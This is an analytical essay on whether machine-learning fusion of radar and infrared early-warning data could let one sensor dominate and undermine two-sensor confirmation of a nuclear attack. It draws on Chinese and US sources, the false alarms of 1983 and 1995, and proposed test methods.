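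The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that Chinese interest in fusing early warning data from different kinds of sensor, and optimism that artificial intelligence can tell real alarms from false ones, undermine any practice of dual phenomenology. It also considers automated retaliation unlikely, so people would presumably still assess the output.

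Fusion would have this effect if the fused score replaced the separate reports, but a system can keep both. It could use the fused score to alert crews on infrared evidence alone, minutes before radar could detect anything, and count the attack as confirmed only after each sensor had passed its own threshold. A commander could still check whether radar had reported an attack.

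## Could a radar-infrared warning model decide on one sensor?

No published experiment appears to have measured dominance in a missile-warning model. The claim that such a model could decide on one sensor while seeming to confirm an attack with both therefore rests on an argument with six premises, all of which must hold for the same system.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| A state trains one model on paired radar and infrared data | Evidence that governments want to fuse such data, but joint training is an inference |
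| The sensors agree in nearly all training cases | Evidence that engineers simulate launches, but the agreement is an inference |
| The model learns one sensor faster | Evidence from other networks, but an inference for missile warning |
| The model therefore relies on that sensor | Evidence from other networks, but an inference for missile warning |
| Ordinary tests do not show this | Follows by arithmetic if the test cases are concordant |
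| Users read the output as two confirmations | An inference that several analysts share |

### What the US military is asking for

The Pentagon is looking for software that resembles the model in the argument. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports on a September request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military. The software would combine satellite imagery, video, radar and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports and produce "confidence-scored alerts". It would have to deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to analysts or directly into automated workflows. However, the request covers space and missile threats in general, and the article doesn't link it to nuclear warning or to a particular training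 method.

Senior officers have favoured this direction for some time. In 2021 Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, promoted AI that would give leaders options based on data from multiple sensors, according to Defense Daily's *AI/ML to Help Provide Advanced Warning to Decision Makers, VanHerck Says*. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, wants to fuse space-based sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better, and that he said AI will not replace humans for key decisions. A Raytheon engineer told Fox News that the company's ground system for infrared warning satellites should remove barriers between satellites, radars and ground equipment, and that the company was adding AI to it.

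AFRL's *Fusion-Based Target Recognition Systems* (2023), a fact sheet from the US Air Force's research laboratory, is more specific about the method. The laboratory's sensors include infrared cameras and imaging radar, and its targets include theater ballistic missiles. It offers both feature-level fusion and decision-level fusion, which combines separate decisions based on each sensor's data. Only feature-level fusion allows joint training of the encoders, and even then engineers could train each encoder separately first. The laboratory is also trying to identify targets for aircraft pilots, not to warn of a nuclear attack.

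These sources are good evidence that the US military wants learned fusion of radar and infrared data, but none of them describes a jointly trained network in the nuclear warning chain.

### The Chinese fusion studies

The Jamestown Foundation's April 2026 analysis links China's sensor fusion directly to two-sensor confirmation. China has large early-warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require reports from both before retaliating. Jamestown judges that China probably does not require both. It describes China as developing an early-warning counterstrike posture, in which China would launch missiles before an attacker's warheads detonated. Testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) also describes a shift toward this posture.

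Such a posture rewards speed. Jamestown cites a 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, but mostly as a technical problem. For example, they have proposed combining several scans and have analysed the natural sources that mislead infrared satellites. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to give leaders more time to decide.

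Jamestown's main claim about fusion is that a command center can apply a two-sensor rule only if it can tell which sensor each detection came from, and that a fused verdict can make the source hard to trace. Under the time pressure of an attack, operators might rely on a confident fused verdict instead of waiting for two independent systems to agree. Jamestown adds that fusing data does not necessarily mean China has no two-sensor rule.

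The analysis cites three studies to support this claim. Xue et al. (dated 2022 in the analysis's text and 2021 in a note) tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors. They belong to military units linked to the Korla missile test complex. The other two studies, from 2017 and 2018, share two authors and use the same type of network, so they are better counted as one line of research.

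Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target*, describe a system that combines a neural network with fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of yes or no. The system fuses several features from several sensors into one result. It then fuses that result with the next moment's, and repeats this until the outcome passes a threshold and the system decides. Li and several co-authors worked at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy, which connects the study to warning, but the abstract names neither radar nor infrared. The study is evidence of learned fusion for recognizing missiles, and using the method to fuse radar with infrared would be a further step.

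A stopping rule like this one could let a single sensor decide even if training had balanced the encoders. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system starts at even odds, each satellite scan of a bright spot multiplies the odds of a missile by five, and the system decides once the probability reaches 95%. The first scan brings the probability to 83% and the second to 96%, so the system decides many minutes before a radar could detect anything. But if both scans show the same sunlit cloud, the second adds no evidence.

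Other Chinese methods try to resolve disagreement between sources before anyone makes a decision. Jin, Lan and colleagues (2013), in *Target Identification Method for BM Based on DSmT*, turn ambiguous and inconsistent data from several sensors into one identification. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Target Recognition Method of Ballistic Mission Based on Experts Trust*, sort evidence into conflicting and non-conflicting groups. *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* weights each source by its reliability and its agreement with the others, which suppresses isolated odd results.

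Suppressing odd results makes sense when the task is to tell a warhead from a decoy, because a single odd reading is often an error. Under a two-sensor rule, though, the odd reading may be the one that should prevent an alarm. If two infrared satellites each give a 90% probability of attack and a radar gives 10%, the equally weighted average is 63%. Giving the satellites weights of 0.4 each because they agree, and the radar 0.2, raises the average to 74%. But a single cloud could have caused both high readings, in which case the weighting would have reduced the influence of the only sensor that was right.

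Jamestown lists three signs that would suggest China does have a two-sensor rule:

- Fused outputs only advise or support the people who assess an attack, and are not the basis for nuclear use.
- Separate algorithms or assessments exist for each type of sensor.
- Leaders and political writers pay more attention to the risk of false alarms in strategic warning.

Jamestown finds few of these signs in Chinese journals and discussions. This is weak evidence that no rule exists, since a government could keep its rules for nuclear use secret while its engineers published papers on sensor fusion. Jamestown also says the question is difficult to judge with high confidence. Separate assessments for each sensor would be the most informative sign about dominance, because a commander could compare them.

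### Simulated launches and sensors that agree

Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prove It Before You Use It* that developers of learned warning tools will need simulated training data because real launches are rare. Similarly, AFRL cannot easily collect enough real sensor data across many operating conditions for its target recognition systems, so it uses synthetic data and measurements of small-scale models.

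Published work on recognizing missiles follows this pattern. In *Midcourse Ballistic Target Recognition Based on ResNet18-SVM*, Yang, Wei and Zhang (2024) trained a network to tell warheads from heavy decoys, light decoys and debris, using radar echoes that came entirely from simulated trajectories and reflections. In *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022) combined several simulated radars but no infrared sensor. In *Research on infrared irradiance data stimulation for ballistic targets recognition*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) simulated how a target's infrared brightness changes over time. Paired radar and infrared data can also be simulated. In *Research on data fusion in ballistic warning simulation system*, Cai, Zheng and Peng (2006) built a simulator to compare fusion methods, mainly for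 infrared sensors and phased-array radars.

The two sensors would agree in nearly all of the simulated cases, though this is an inference. A simulator that flies a missile past both sensors will normally produce a plume and an echo. The simplest way to simulate a harmless case is to leave the missile out, which produces neither. A designer would have to think to add a cloud that reflects sunlight or a piece of debris that returns a radar echo.

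Real operations weaken this premise, because solar glare and old rocket bodies produce many cases where the two sensors disagree. Engineers who trained on archives of these events would have many such cases, all of them harmless. They would lose these cases if they kept only detections that matched across both sensors, as the drone study did. How they build the dataset therefore matters more than the scarcity of real attacks.

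### Which sensor would come to dominate

Studies of many kinds of network, including those that combine physical sensors, have found that joint training often favours one input. In a warning model, infrared seems likely to dominate because a rocket plume is bright and the infrared data arrive first. Suppose engineers train on one snapshot per minute of a 30-minute flight, and radar first detects the missile after 15 minutes. About half of the snapshots would contain no radar detection for the radar encoder to learn from. In the rest, infrared may already have removed most of the error.

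The model could instead come to rely on radar, depending on what engineers train it to predict. Detecting a plume in infrared is nearly enough to tell whether someone has launched a missile, but a radar track may be more useful for judging whether the missile threatens North America, because it can be used to predict the impact point. A simulator could also give radar an artificial advantage by producing echoes with too little clutter. The experiments therefore suggest that one sensor may dominate, but not that it will be infrared.

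A model that learns faster from one sensor at first will not always keep relying on it, because engineers can give each encoder its own loss or use decision-level fusion. Neither method guarantees that the fusion step will give radar much weight. Lasting reliance on the faster-learned sensor is plausible in a conventionally trained model, but much less certain in one whose engineers knew about the problem.

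### What testers and users would notice

In the earlier comparison, average accuracy on concordant test cases could not distinguish between models A, B and C. Military Times reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants contractors to demonstrate "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. Its account mentions no test of how much each sensor contributes.

A long record of correct answers would not help much. Falcone and colleagues explain that a warning model will correctly report "no attack" again and again, which can convince people that it is more accurate than it is. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right in all 1,544 of NORAD's routine conferences in 1979.

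AFRL tested in more detail, comparing fused results with single-sensor results under different lighting, using simulated data from two optical bands. The mid-wave infrared band helped at night, when the shorter-wavelength band did poorly, and the shorter band helped in the early morning, when targets blended into the background in mid-wave infrared. A test like this could show that a model doesn't use one sensor. It would not necessarily show what happens when one sensor produces a strong false signal, such as from a sunlit cloud that can look like a launch, because a dark image contains little information.

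The belief that users would read the output as two confirmations rests on arguments about how people respond to automated systems. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* argues that staff would have too little time to check an AI system's decision and could only believe it. Falcone and colleagues compare an operator who interprets radar data with one who receives only an algorithm's conclusion about whether an attack is in progress. They expect people further from the original data to overestimate a system's accuracy more, a tendency called automation bias. These concerns are reasonable, but neither source tests whether an operator would mistake one sensor's evidence for two.

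Existing procedures may protect against the mistake. According to the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3*, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction explains how to use dual phenomenology to determine the threat level of a possible missile event detected from space. An officer following a rule about sensors would presumably ask for a radar report rather than accept a high score.

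The mistake would be easier to make if the score appeared next to a satellite report. A commander might see an infrared alarm and a fused alert at 95% and count them as two sources, but if infrared dominates the model, both are the same evidence. This is an inference, but the mistake could happen even if everyone understood the rule, as long as the fused alert didn't show how much radar contributed.

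### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Two historical false alarms show what such a model might have reported. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, only the satellites reported missiles. Their report had passed the prescribed checks, and bidt notes that the regulations required Petrov to pass the warning on. A program that only followed those regulations would have passed it on.

The second alarm began with radar. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Russia's infrared satellites mainly watched American missile fields at the time, so this thought experiment assumes they reported nothing.

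In the table, the infrared-dominated model is model A from the earlier comparison, and the both-required model is model C. The radar-dominated model is model A with its two weights swapped.

| Case | Infrared-dominated | Radar-dominated | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983: infrared report only | 95% | 8% | 5% |
| 1995: radar report only | 8% | 95% | 5% |
| 1995: if infrared had also reported the rocket | 97% | 97% | 95% |

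Each dominated model gets one alarm right and the other badly wrong. A team that tested only on the Soviet alarm would approve the radar-dominated model and might conclude that the model required confirmation from both sensors. The team would have to test on the 1995 case to find the error.

The last row shows a limit of a two-sensor rule. The Norwegian rocket was real and had a plume, so a satellite with a good view of Andøya could have detected it. Both sensors would then have been right about the launch, and the both-required model would still have given a 95% probability of attack. Two types of sensor can confirm a launch without confirming an attack. In 1995, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

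In the 1983 case, the meaning of the score also depends on when someone reads it. At the moment of the satellite alarm, any warheads would still have been below the radars' horizon. A radar value of zero could therefore mean either that the radar had searched and found nothing or that it could not yet detect the missiles. Engineers often replace missing data with the average from training. If half of the training cases were attacks, that average would be 0.5 here, and the both-required model would give 50% before radar could detect anything. The infrared-dominated model would give 96%. A user could easily mistake the 50% for partial confirmation, although it would reflect only the average that engineers had substituted for the missing radar data.

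### Teaching the model about false alarms

Adding false alarms to the training data can give a neglected sensor more weight, but the choice of false alarms matters a great deal.

Suppose a model has the same yes-or-no inputs, I and R, as models A, B and C. Its training data contain attacks, which both sensors report, and quiet periods, which neither reports. It trains for a long time on the cross-entropy loss. When a weighted sum can separate the cases perfectly, gradient descent gradually approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which keeps the nearest examples as far away as possible. The table shows the results of adding different false alarms to the training data, scaled so that the nearest training examples have logits of 3 or −3.

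| False alarms added to training | Learned logit | Infrared only | Radar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3I + 3R − 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Infrared only | 6R − 3 | 5% | 95% |
| Radar only | 6I − 3 | 95% | 5% |
| Both kinds | 6I + 6R − 9 | 5% | 5% |

Adding only infrared false alarms to the training data makes the model ignore infrared completely, because radar alone then separates every attack from every harmless case. A team that added hundreds of examples of sunlit clouds because of the Soviet alarm could therefore build a model that would fail on the Norwegian rocket. With both radar and infrared false alarms, the model learns to require reports from both sensors.

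The calculation is idealized, and a deep network trained on images and radar tracks would not follow it exactly. It also leaves out real attacks that one sensor misses. If the training data contained those as well as false alarms, the same pair of reports would sometimes mean an attack and sometimes a harmless event, and the model's answer would depend on how often each occurred. The engineers would in effect choose that answer by deciding how many examples of each to include.

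In one of AFRL's experiments, classifiers did poorly under lighting conditions that were absent from the training data, but a sparse sample from all conditions helped significantly. By analogy, a warning model might need only a modest number of false alarms in its training data, provided they covered every important type. But it is hard to know all the types in advance, and nobody would have thought to simulate the faulty chip that caused false alarms in 1980.

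### Radar data that arrive late, and reports that arrive separately

The delay between the two sensors might itself protect against a mistaken confirmation. Everyone involved would know that an alert in the first minutes of an ICBM flight could not include radar evidence, and would watch for a change once the missile came into the radars' view. UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) describes such a process, in which satellites detect the launch, radars refine the trajectory and software updates the threat assessment.

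Because of the delay, the radar result arrives after the infrared result, but a score dominated by infrared would barely change in response. With the weights used above, the score would rise from 95% to 97% if radar confirmed the attack and stay at 95% if radar found nothing. Someone watching the screen could take the steady 95% to mean that the new data supported the alarm. It would be much more useful to tell them clearly that radar had searched the right area and found nothing.

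A commander with separate sensor reports could get that message without understanding the model, much as officers in 1980 could check displays fed directly by the sensors. This is the best reply to the whole argument, since a model dominated by one sensor does limited harm if people can easily check the separate reports themselves.

It depends on whether modernization keeps those displays. In a fictional scene set in 2028, Falcone and colleagues imagine an American operator who used to check each warning against his sensor's raw data but can no longer access it because of new software. He has less than two minutes to report. The scene is not evidence that any real system works this way, but CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* describes a real trend in which systems for warning, tracking and targeting increasingly merge into a single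 picture, with help from machine learning. A merged picture can still let users open each sensor's report, but many might not do so under a short deadline.

### Testing a model with mismatched pairs

A direct test would pair one sensor's recording of a launch with the other sensor's recording of a quiet period. Engineers would need real or simulated recordings of both conditions from both sensors, and a trained model with fixed weights. They would feed the model four kinds of pair: launch data from both sensors, quiet data from both, infrared launch data with quiet radar data, and radar launch data with quiet infrared data.

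Mismatched pairs avoid a problem with blanking a sensor. Blank data may look like a broken instrument, whereas a quiet recording looks like a working sensor that detected nothing. Mismatched pairs also have a clear right answer. For a question about confirmation, the answer should always be "not confirmed", whichever sensor is correct.

The test should record logits as well as alarms. For the infrared-dominated model, the average logit would be −3 when both recordings are quiet, 3 when only the infrared recording shows a launch, −2.5 when only the radar recording does, and 3.5 when both do. Switching the infrared recording from quiet to launch would therefore raise the logit by 6, while switching the radar recording would raise it by 0.5.

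Engineers would also have to vary the strength of each signal, because an unusually bright infrared event can trigger even the model meant to require both sensors. They could make the infrared event steadily brighter while the radar detects nothing, and record the brightness at which the model raises an alarm. A model that truly requires both sensors would not raise an alarm at any brightness.

A model might give an artificial pair a low score because the two recordings came from different days and do not fit together, rather than because radar found nothing. To help separate these explanations, engineers could pair the infrared recording of one launch with the radar recording of another launch from the same site on nearly the same path. If the score stays high for these pairs but drops when radar found nothing, joining the recordings probably did not cause the drop. Engineers could also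 pair launches from different continents. A model that checks whether the tracks match should reject these pairs.

The number of recordings limits what engineers can conclude from the test. With 100 infrared launches and 100 quiet radar recordings, they could form 10,000 pairs, but these would still contain only 100 different launches. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of infrared launches trigger a false confirmation, they would need about 300 independent launches with no failures. Simulating that many launches is feasible, but recording them with real missiles would be much harder. Engineers would also have to run the test separately for each phase of flight.

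### Two verdicts with a rule above them

A system can avoid much of this uncertainty by using separate networks for infrared and radar data, each with its own loss and alarm threshold. A simple rule would then confirm an attack only if both networks reported it and their tracks belonged to the same object. *Robust Ground Target Detection by SAR and IR Sensor Fusion* lists a logical AND among the standard ways to combine separate radar and infrared detections.

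Besides "attack" and "no attack", each network would need an output for when its sensor has no view yet. The rule could then distinguish an infrared alarm that is waiting for radar data from one that radar data contradict. In 1983 the status would have been "waiting" at first and "contradicted" some minutes later. In 1995, when the satellites had no view of Andøya, it would have remained "waiting", and an officer would have known that the lack of a satellite alarm was not evidence against a launch.

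Infrared data could still influence the radar network's output through the cues that satellites send to radars. If the network's inputs include a missile's expected position from a cue, it may learn that a cue usually means an attack and repeat the satellite's conclusion. Engineers could use the cue to point the radar but keep it out of the network, then test the network with cues that point the radar at empty sky.

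Separate networks can also share errors if they learn from the same simulator. Falcone and colleagues warn that faulty intelligence about foreign missiles would bias the training data, and that a model trained too heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. If the simulator models a missile incorrectly, it would get both the plume and the radar echo wrong, so both networks could make the same mistake and the rule would count it as agreement. Using independent teams and simulators for the two networks would reduce this risk at considerable cost, but both teams might still depend on the same intelligence reports.
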